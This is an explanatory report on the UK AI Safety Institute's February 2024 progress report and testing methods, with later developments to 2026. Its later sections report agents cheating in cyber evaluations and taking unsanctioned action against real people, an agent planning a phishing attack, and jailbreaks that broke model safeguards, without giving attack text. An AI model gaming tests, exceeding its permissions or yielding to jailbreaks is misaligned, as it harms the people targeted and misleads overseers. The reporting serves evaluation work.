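# The UK AI Safety Institute's approach to evaluations and third progress report, February 2024

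## From the 2023 taskforce to the third progress report

The AI Safety Institute is a research body that the UK government launched in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In February 2024 it published two short documents about its work. *AI Safety Institute* (2024), dated 5 February, was the third progress report by the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and covered staff, leadership and priorities. "AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations", published on 9 February, was the institute's first public account of how it tests models. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

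In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers had argued for such a body on the grounds that most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and no government could verify the results. Other countries soon followed, and *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's review of the institute's first twelve months, reported ten equivalent bodies by November 2024. The February documents are therefore an early record of what a government expected this kind of testing to involve, and several of their claims are specific enough to check.

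A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, for instance by making it refuse a question about weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes institute staff sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax, until it complied. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds them can run the model and look inside it, while everyone else can only send it questions through the company's service.

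### The taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in the spring of 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials modelled it on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit, and the institute that grew out of it had £100 million of public funding. At first it lacked people who understood the technology. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled that when he arrived as chair in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Secretary of State. Hogarth also had a conflict of interest because he was an early backer of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the government wanted to test. He sold the stake after he joined, The New York Times reported.

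The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September. The taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) followed on 30 October, two days before the first global AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. It announced that the research team had tripled its capacity and that 11 outside organisations were now working with it on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

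Twenty-eight countries signed the summit's declaration on AI risk, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models. On the last day, 2 November, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute and keep Hogarth as chair and the same advisory board. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

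The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the new body, which would not be a regulator, three functions. It would develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems, carry out foundational safety research, and pass information voluntarily between governments, companies, academics and the public. The department included research because it thought evaluations alone could not make AI safe and might have basic limits as a way of assessing risk.

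### What Hogarth reported in February 2024

Three months later, Hogarth had news under each of these headings, though much more under some than others. On evaluations, he reported that pre-deployment testing had started on models from leading companies, but he named no company or model and gave no results. The tests were to cover misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The same report advertised for a head of engineering and leads for the cyber and safeguards teams, so the institute had begun testing while still hiring some of the staff who would run it.

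Outside organisations were helping to build the tests. Hogarth said the partner network had doubled since the previous report to over 20, which is consistent with the 11 partners it had in October. He named three new members: Fuzzy Labs, a machine-learning engineering firm; Pattern Labs, which specialises in the security risks of AI models; and FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research. The total doesn't show how much each partner did, because a contractor writing a whole set of tests counts the same as one giving occasional advice.

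The third progress report, in February 2024, had only two sentences on foundational research. Hogarth wrote that the institute wanted to look beyond evaluations and that readers would hear more in the coming months, but he gave no project, budget or date. The 2023 policy paper had been more concrete, with examples such as research into why testers sometimes underestimate what a system can do. This part of the plan later grew. By June 2026, the institute had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams through a programme called the Alignment Project, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a new head.

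The institute's work on information exchange was mostly for the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. Countries at Bletchley had agreed to commission a review of existing research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries, and the UK government had asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. The review would make no policy recommendations. The institute provided the secretariat. Hogarth announced that the report's principles had been published and that its advisory panel, drawn from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, had just met for the first time. The institute delivered an interim version within months, in May 2024.

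Hogarth also quoted praise for the institute from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Yann LeCun of Meta. All four worked for companies that develop AI models. The institute depended on voluntary cooperation, so their goodwill mattered, but their praise is weak evidence that it was doing its job well.

### Arrivals and departures

Hogarth wrote more about staff than about anything else. Geoffrey Irving was to join as a research director from Google DeepMind, where he had led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of future, more general AI. He had earlier run a team at OpenAI and was best known for "debate", a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human can judge answers too difficult to check directly. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted the taskforce would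 ever hire someone like Irving. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was to be the second new research director and lead the work on societal impacts. Yarin Gal, an associate professor, was already a research director. Hogarth also singled out Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI in October 2023.

The institute announced two departures several paragraphs further down, in a passage about how it had used the months since the summit to "consolidate and strengthen the team". David Krueger, an assistant professor who had spent six months helping to set up the taskforce and the institute, was returning to academia and advocacy. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director only in October, would find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue with other projects.

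Politico's technology newsletter treated the same facts as bad news. *Rishi bides his time on AI*, by Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke, reported on 6 February that the institute had lost "two of its most high-profile hires", both after less than six months. The trade association techUK welcomed the appointments in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) but called Chowdhury's exit a "notable loss".

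The two accounts differ little on the facts, except on whether Krueger stayed for six months or slightly less. Manancourt and colleagues quoted Hogarth on the reasons for the departure and cited no other source, so their newsletter is not evidence of a falling-out. But they were right on the important point, that a research director had left within about four months of being announced, which a reader of Hogarth's passage on consolidation could easily miss. Hogarth's phrase "in part" also implies further reasons, which he did not give.

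### Counting years of experience

After the departures, Hogarth turned to what he called the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator), the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce had promised in its first progress report to hold itself accountable by tracking this total, which the report called a "metric for state capacity", according to Computer Weekly. The department's one researcher had 3 years of experience in June 2023. The total rose to 50 years eleven weeks later, 150 by the end of October, and 168 in January 2024.

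Hogarth wrote that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers. If they were the whole team, their 168 years of experience would average 7.3 years each, which would make the team fairly senior. But *Third progress report*, the summary on the AI Safety Institute's website, gives the figure as 23 *new* researchers since October. In that case, there were probably earlier recruits too, and the average was lower. It would also mean that 23 arrivals had raised the total by only 18 years, less than one year each, unless the people leaving took a great deal of experience with them. A team of 23 seems likelier, given that the institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May. Either way, 7.3 is best read as an upper estimate.

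Counting years of frontier AI experience made sense in the summer of 2023, when it was unclear whether a government department could attract people from this field at all. The rise from 3 years to 150 in under five months showed convincingly that it could. After that, the total is much less informative. Eight people with 21 years each and 56 people with three both make 168, but they would be very different teams. The total also rises without new hires. If 23 people simply stay in their jobs, they add almost two years a month between them, which perhaps accounts for four to six of the 18 years gained between November and January. Hogarth also did not define a year of frontier AI experience. On a strict definition, a biosecurity specialist would add nothing to the total, although testing a model for help with biological weapons depends on such people.

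Even at face value, growth in the indicator had slowed sharply. It tripled in the eight or so weeks before the Bletchley summit, then rose by 12 per cent over the next two or three months. In the fourth progress report, in May 2024, Hogarth gave a headcount but no total for years of experience.

### Hiring and leadership since

Hogarth had set a headcount target of 50 to 60 people by the end of 2024. By May the institute had over 30 technical researchers, he reported in its fourth progress report, up from 23 a little more than three months earlier. At that rate, about two new researchers a month, the team would have ended the year at around 45, so the institute needed to hire faster to meet the target. In a report of 28 May, the Commons science and technology committee praised an "impressive and growing" team and asked the next government to continue empowering the institute to recruit, according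 to Research Professional News.

It is unclear whether the institute met the target on time. Ilott and Leung's November 2024 review reported evaluations of 16 models but gave no staff number. The institute later passed the target by a wide margin. The June 2026 advertisement put it at roughly 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The New York Times had reported "roughly 100 employees" a month earlier, which probably refers to the technical staff alone. "Technical staff" may be a broader category than the "technical researchers" of 2024, but it is hardly broad enough to account for a fourfold rise. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament two weeks after the third progress report, gave a combined total of about 200 officials for the institute and the government's whole AI policy directorate.

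Part of the explanation is that the institute got permission to hire without open competition. Civil service posts normally require it, but it is slow, and the specialists the institute wanted were used to moving from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) gives the regulator's account. The institute asked for help in 2024, and the Commission used its legal power to grant exemptions. It approved whole categories of jobs at once, on condition that candidates went through several technical and behavioural interviews and that the institute reported back. The Commission began with a small number of posts, allowed more as it gained confidence, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations. Pay remained a handicap. Below the senior leadership, the maximum salary in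 2026 was £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, and many recruits had turned down packages worth millions.

In February 2024, Hogarth presented five people, including himself, as the institute's leaders. Three of them still had a role there in November 2026. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists Hogarth as chair, Summerfield as a research director and Leung as vice-chair. Irving, who became chief scientist, and Gal have left, and the institute's *Careers* page gives their titles as "former". The second research director is now Pawan Mudigonda, previously of Google DeepMind.

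Leung's role has shrunk recently. She became chief technology officer in May 2024 and the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Oliver Ilott, who had run the organisation since its taskforce days, was promoted within the department, and Adam Beaumont of the intelligence agency GCHQ replaced him as interim director. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

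Summerfield has stayed, but the government has since narrowed its description of the work he came to lead. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed biased outputs and discrimination among the societal impacts that the institute would test for. When the technology secretary renamed the institute in February 2025, he said in a statement to Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, and that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. The research areas on the institute's website in late 2026 include human influence and societal resilience, but not bias.

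## How the institute said it would test models, and the limits it stated

In its document of 9 February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four ways of testing a model: automated question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of AI agents. It described each in about two sentences. Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave more practical detail, including the resources each technique requires and its limitations.

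### The four techniques

For its automated question sets, the institute asks several models the same questions and compares their answers, which gives a first indication of what each model knows about a subject. Software marks the answers, which saves human labour. Experts write a marking guide, a second language model applies it, and the institute calibrates that model against marks from human experts.

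The automated marking is imperfect. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024, reported that the marker passed less than 1 per cent of the time when human experts had failed an answer. It was much less reliable on partly correct answers, where its agreement with the experts was 0.52 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.8. An exam also differs from the way people use a chatbot, and in October 2024 the institute advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

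In red-teaming, specialists interact with the model to test what it can do and try to break its safeguards. They might split a crime into fairly well-defined steps and see which ones the model can help with, or start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. A specialist can follow up a surprising answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But expert time is expensive, so red-teaming covers fewer subjects, and the institute usually tested each scenario only once. A single test is weak evidence because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt.

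A human uplift study measures people rather than the model. Uplift is the difference between two success rates:

uplift = success with the model − success with existing tools

In an invented example, 200 volunteers with no scientific training attempt the same harmless planning task. Of the 100 who have only web search, 20 succeed. Of the 100 who also have an AI model, 35 succeed, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. If 35 people in each group had succeeded, the uplift would be zero, however impressive the model's answers looked. It would be negative if wrong answers from the model caused fewer people to succeed with it than with web search alone.

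This is the only one of the four techniques that directly tests whether a model makes a would-be attacker more dangerous than a search engine already does, but it is slow. By May 2024 the institute was running these studies as randomised controlled trials, which assign people to groups by chance. The task has to be safe to attempt but still reveal something about a harmful one. The institute conceded in October that it could not run such studies for every subject of concern, so it also uses them to work out what level of ability is worrying, then watches for that level with cheaper tests.

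How large an effect looks in these studies depends on the measure used. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol of people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would imply a 54 per cent success rate with a model, an uplift of 34 percentage points. If only 2 per cent had succeeded, it would imply about 9 per cent with a model, an uplift of about 7 points.

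Agent evaluations test whether a model can carry out a task over many steps. The tester connects the model to a "scaffold", software that gives it tools such as a web browser and helps it recover from errors. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Software can then check whether the agent succeeded.

The result depends heavily on the set-up, because a better scaffold or a larger computing budget can turn a failure into a success. In the May 2024 tests, the institute cut agents off after 300,000 tokens (small chunks of text) on short tasks and 10 million on long ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, staff have since found that raising such caps changes the measured ability. They reported in July 2026 that they had found cheating in all of their cyber evaluations, so a captured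 flag may not prove the skill the task was designed to test. In another case, agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The February 2024 document contained no warning about any of these problems.

### How shallow tests direct deeper ones

The institute did not plan to use every technique on every model. In February 2024 it called the question sets "broad but shallow" and said their results would point the red-teamers towards the right subjects. By October it was piloting three levels of testing:

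| Level | What it involves | When the institute uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attack strategies, some red-teaming | When light tests suggest a relevant advance on earlier models | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard result | Several weeks |

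Staff designed the experiments and drafted the form of the report before they received the model, to save time ahead of a release. This also made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards that suited the results.

This is a sensible way to ration expert time, but it relies heavily on the automated tests. If they miss an ability, nothing triggers the deeper work. The institute listed such false negatives as an open scientific question. It also said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a determined user could get from a model, for instance by training it further or attaching better tools. Its evaluations are therefore most likely to err by underestimating what a model can do.

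### What the institute tested, and which models

The 9 February document explained the four areas that Hogarth's progress report had listed. Under misuse, the institute would look at chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks, where it said harm could be large-scale. Societal impacts covered the effects of AI on individuals and society, including the tasks people use it for at home and at work. Under autonomous systems, the institute would examine whether agents that act online with little supervision could copy themselves, deceive or persuade people, or build more capable AI. Under safeguards, it would examine how well they withstand attack.

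The first three areas came from a government discussion paper written for the Bletchley summit. The institute then consulted industry and academia and settled on risks that were "both significant and plausible" and for which it had the skills in-house or could find a partner. Because the choice depended partly on skills, a risk's absence from the list does not mean the institute thought it small. The institute said it was surveying other risks and would build the capacity to work on them. In October 2024 it said it had also made its choices because government has special expertise in national security and because it wanted to avoid repeating others' work.

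The institute could not test every model that companies released, so it ranked them by the estimated risk that they had harmful abilities. Factors included how accessible a model was likely to be and how much computing power was used to train it, since models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. Both openly released and restricted models were eligible for testing.

Computing power is a worse guide to the danger from specialised models. The institute's definition of advanced AI included "highly capable narrow AI models" that could cause harm in one field, but a model trained only on biological data might need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. In October 2024 the institute accepted that its method could miss risky systems. It has since looked at some of them, including in an October 2026 assessment of a safeguard for protein models whose weights anyone can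 download.

### Should the institute test models or set standards?

Marc Warner, chief executive of one of the institute's contractors, thought it should leave much of the testing to others. His London AI company, Faculty, did work for the institute that included testing whether prompts could get models to breach their safety guidelines. In a Guardian interview shortly before the February document came out, he praised the institute's "really great start" but warned that it could end up "red teaming everything" and build up a backlog. He wanted it to write standards that other governments and companies could test against, which he called "a much more scalable, long-term vision".

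The department replied that governments had "a key role" in testing, and that the institute was already running evaluations, doing research and sharing information that would help policymakers worldwide. Warner had not denied that governments had a role, and the parts of the reply that the Guardian quoted did not address the backlog.

Warner had a commercial interest, because his firm sells red-teaming and would probably gain if more organisations had to test to a common standard. His point about capacity was fair, though, and the institute conceded it within days. The better objection is that there was little to standardise yet. The institute said the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice", and it is hard to write good ones without running many tests first. An article by CEPA, a think tank, also said that different risks need different expertise, and reported doubts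 that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

On 10 May 2024, ministers announced the free release of Inspect, the software library that the institute had built for its own tests (UK government, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, 2024). Testers use it to run a set of tasks on a model and score its knowledge, reasoning or ability to act autonomously. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, and argue that it could become the industry standard. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released more of its testing software, along with a guide for organisations that want to build their own platform.

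Shared software makes tests easier to repeat and compare, but it doesn't determine which abilities to test or what score should stop a release. Agreement on method has come more slowly. An international network of institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), almost two and a half years after Warner's interview.

### The stated limits and the case for secrecy

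The institute said in February 2024 that its tests were "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and were not meant to designate any system as "safe". It would give companies feedback without warranting its accuracy, and it took no responsibility for their decisions to release a model. It said it was "not a regulator" but a "secondary check". *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, Buckley's (2024) summary for techUK's members, described the tests as early warning signs of potential harm.

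The institute also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential, "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", and publish only a selection of results. If a developer trains a model on the questions, a high score on a test of scientific knowledge or a perfect record of refusing harmful requests may show only that the model has seen the questions before. The institute wrote ten capture-the-flag challenges of its own for the May 2024 tests because public ones might already be in a model's training data. It also has to guard its questions from the company whose model it is testing, since the model often runs on that company's servers. In October 2024 it suggested that companies guarantee not to log the questions. Some test material would also be dangerous in itself if published.

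These are reasons to hide questions and dangerous details, but the institute's wording in February covered its methodology in general. Outsiders cannot judge whether a result is sound unless they know how many questions there were, who marked them, what human baseline the institute used and which model it tested. The May 2024 results showed that the institute could publish most of this safely. It gave the number of questions, the performance of human experts and the error rate of its automated marker, and kept the sensitive questions private. It did not name the five models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers also could not tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

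That changed in November 2024, when the UK and US institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report, from the US standards agency NIST (2024), has sections on how the UK team designed and scored its cyber tests. Other UK tests in the same exercise were still what NIST's summary called "privately developed evaluations". That month, the institute also released dozens of evaluations for public use. It has since published reports on other named models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute withheld names again, explaining that it aimed to show trends and not to compare developers.

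### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, argued that the government's approach was failing to provide "appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe". It drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations. It agreed that tests are easy to game, and added that developers can choose the tests that suit them. It also warned that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour or override its safety features. A company could therefore give the AI Safety Institute one version and release another, which the paper called a "bait-and-switch".

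Their most basic objection was that safety is not a property of a model that testers can measure "in a vacuum". Regulators assessing a new drug know fairly well who will take it and for what, but a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products, and testing the model reveals little about the safety of any one of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government's testers to work with sector regulators on products in their real settings, and called for legal powers over model access and release.

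*Early lessons*, published five months later, covers much of the same ground, though it was not presented as a reply. The institute agreed that the science was too young for outside evaluators to serve a "certification" function. It thought they could still check companies' claims independently, find weaknesses that developers had missed, improve the science of testing and keep governments informed. It also wanted to test models again after significant updates, which would reduce but not remove the problem of changing versions.

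The two sides therefore agreed that a test result cannot certify a model as safe. The critique applies most to anyone who treats the institute's work as a safety check on finished products, which the institute had said from the start it was not. How much the setting matters depends on the risk. Reliable help with a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any product that lets users get it, but whether a model's advice is good for a patient or a job applicant depends far more on the product and the person using it. So testing models on their own is easier to defend for misuse than for societal impacts. Even for misuse, a result for one version is little evidence of how a later version with weaker safeguards would behave. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute making the more moderate case that current methods offer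 "useful insights" but policymakers should be wary of relying on them alone.

### The change of scope in 2025

The UK government said in its press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security "from the start".

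Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the February 2024 document, in which one of the three case studies was about bias and the institute said it would build on that work. But bias had become less prominent before the renaming. The institute's October 2024 description of societal impacts covered the manipulation of people's beliefs, the quality of AI advice and, as a recent addition, criminal misuse, but not bias. Kyle's statement therefore describes the institute of late 2024 more fairly than the institute of that February.

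In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias in other ways, such as its AI assurance programme and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination. As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models before release, so it is not clear that anyone took over that work. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from specialists, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The rest of the societal work continued, and the December 2025 trends report included findings on political persuasion and emotional dependence.

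### Which limits remain in 2026

Most of the limits from February 2024 still apply. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, MPs wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies still decide what to release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly with the institute in October, quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

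The institute now keeps less of its work confidential, but it withheld the details of high-risk tests from its trends report, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it shared much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It also still presents its tests as partial. The trends report describes its results as a snapshot that may not carry over to real use and may underestimate what models can do. The 2026 findings on computing caps and cheating give more specific reasons for this caution.

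The institute repeated its refusal to call any model "safe" in May 2024, when it said its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe", and again in October in its remarks on certification. It has restated its other limits more recently. Its later warnings about the gap between tests and real use are consistent with the refusal but less direct.

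## The findings published in February 2024 and what later tests showed

About half of the February 2024 document consisted of three case studies, on misuse, bias and autonomous systems, drawn from work the taskforce and its partners had done for the Bletchley summit. The AI Safety Institute warned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, "not to present robust evaluations research". It is unclear how far this warning applied to the misuse findings, because the institute introduced them separately, as research that had "produced quantitative evidence". It published a score for only one of the four misuse findings.

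### Do models help novices more than a web search?

For the first misuse study, the security firm Trail of Bits examined whether language models help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. The firm split an attack into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or extracting data, and scored the models on each by comparison with experts. It concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" in which a model would make a novice more capable or faster.

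The scores were based on expert judgement, and the institute acknowledged that it had no baseline of people working without a model, so the study could not measure uplift. A model that does half as well as an expert might be a great help to a beginner, or no help at all if the beginner could have found the same answer online. The only example the institute gave was of a model writing a convincing fake social media persona, which someone could use to spread disinformation but which is not a hacking task.

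The institute also compared models with web search. The two often gave about the same level of information, though the models were sometimes faster. In some cases a model could coach the user and help fix problems, which a search engine can't do. But models were also "frequently wrong" and might leave a novice worse off. The institute gave no figures for these findings, so they justified little beyond running proper trials.

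In later trials, the biology results favoured the models. The 4.7-fold odds in the virus-recovery study, which the AI Security Institute gave in its December 2025 trends report, had a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, and even the low end is a large effect. The institute also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This link with heavier use is weaker evidence, because more able or more motivated people may have used the model more.

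Results for fraud look different so far, with most responses offering little help. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reported more than 20,000 tests of 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Staff scored each response on whether a criminal could use it directly and whether it gathered information better than a basic web search. Scores were low for 88.5 per cent of responses on the first measure and 67.5 per cent on the second. Only 5 to 7 per cent looked ready to use or showed specialised insight. Nearly all of those came from open-weight models, which anyone can download, whose safeguards were weakened or missing. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful.

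This study was far bigger than the Trail of Bits one but shares its main weakness. The institute developed the scoring guides with law-enforcement experts and did not compare people working with and without a model. Many low scores were refusals, so the averages reflect how often models refused as well as how capable they were. The tests left out generated voices, images and video, which many newer frauds rely on. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), the full paper, points out that incident reports rarely name the model involved, so real cases can't easily supply the missing evidence.

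### From 101 microbiology questions to expert level

The misuse finding with a published score was about scientific knowledge. Between 2021 and 2023, the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent. With so few questions, some of the rise could be luck. The usual formula for the sampling error of a proportion p on n questions is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

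A score of 60 per cent on 101 questions has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points and a 95 per cent range of roughly 50 to 70 per cent. The range for the 5 per cent score is about 2 to 11 per cent. The ranges are far apart, so the improvement was real, at least on questions like these.

The meaning of the 60 per cent figure was much less clear, because the institute did not publish the questions, name the models or say how a human expert would have scored. Its May 2024 tests of five models did include a comparison with human experts. They used over 600 private questions in chemistry and biology. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts, though one was marginally weaker and another gave more incomplete answers. The human baseline was fairly limited, since only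 two experts answered each basic biology question.

By December 2025 the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than the experts on the institute's biology questions. The experts had scored only 38 per cent, which implies a model score of about 61 per cent. The February 2024 document reported almost the same score on a different and probably easier test, which shows that a score means little without a human baseline. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the models' lead over the experts was almost 90 per cent. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

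The institute used the microbiology trend to argue that future models would "likely be substantially more capable" in the areas it worried about. This forecast was right, although one set of 101 questions was weak evidence for such a broad claim.

### How easily safeguards break

The Guardian reported the February findings under a headline that AI safeguards "can easily be broken", a fair reflection of the institute's own heading that they "can be easily bypassed". Working with Faculty, the institute had found that basic prompting got past a model's safeguards immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could use them. Sometimes a harmful request did not trigger the safeguards at all.

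The institute gave limited evidence for its headline finding. It did not say how many models it had tried, how many requests it had made or how often they succeeded. Using basic prompts, it obtained help with a "dual-use task", meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. Readers could conclude that some safeguards failed quickly, but not that all of them did or that the answers were dangerous.

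The May 2024 tests largely closed that gap. Staff asked four models harmful questions, first directly and then using simple attacks developed on one set of questions and tested on another. Most models usually refused when asked directly, though one complied with up to 28 per cent of the institute's private questions. When the attacks were used, all four complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks also barely reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably not much worse either. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* and Tech.eu both noted that the institute had released only some of its results.

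Safeguards have since become harder to break, though unevenly. In its December 2025 report, the institute said it had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. But the expert time needed to break the safeguards on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, and the institute found the safeguards against other kinds of harmful request much easier to break. More capable models were not reliably better protected, since capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

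In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and it is compatible with the institute's results, because a model can resist jailbreaks better than its predecessor and still be vulnerable to them. The word "easily" is out of date for the best-protected systems, at least for biology, but it still applies to open-weight models, whose users can strip out the safeguards cheaply.

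### Bias in images and career advice

For its second case study, the institute repeated work by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), who had found that image generators reproduce stereotypes. It gave the same prompts to a wider range of newer models and took the first 12 images from each, which kept staff from picking striking examples, though 12 is a small sample. The newer models produced better images but still reproduced stereotypes. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly people who were not white.

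The institute designed the other bias test itself. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers and had a language model act as a friend giving career advice, changing only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. One profile was of a teenager interested in French and history:

| Parents | Model recommends diplomat | Model recommends historian |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 93% | 4% |
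| Less affluent | 13% | 74% |

This test has the cleanest design in the document. The parents' background was the only detail about the teenager that changed, so it must explain any consistent difference in the advice. The institute did not say how many times it ran the test, but it would need at least 27 runs to get both 93 and 4 per cent after rounding. With that many runs, a gap of 80 points is far too large to be due to chance.

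The example covers only one profile and one model, and the institute chose it for publication. The institute said advice varied by sex as well as class but gave no figures for sex. The test was also supposed to capture a real effect on earnings, but the document contains no estimate of one.

The institute planned to study psychological effects and effects on people's beliefs next, and it later did so. In one experiment in the December 2025 report, chatbots and web search improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. The report does not cover bias, which the government had removed from the institute's focus ten months earlier. None of the titles in the institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 mention bias either. The career-advice test would take few resources to repeat on current models, but the institute does not appear to have done so.

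### Agents that carry out attacks

The third case study began with a phishing attack, a scam that tricks someone into handing over private information. METR, a research lab that tests AI agents, instructed an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered to be the target, and gave it no other input. The agent made its own plan. In one attempt, it researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up a fake university website or an account to send the email from. The institute concluded that agents could plan and act but were not yet fully autonomous because they "regularly get stuck".

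The February 2024 finding on agents came from one target and an unstated number of attempts, so it could not show how often agents fail, but the May 2024 results supported the general conclusion. The two best agents completed 20 to 40 per cent of tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none of the longer tasks, which could take an expert four to 20 hours. The strongest models solved over half of 83 hacking puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on 12 written for university students.

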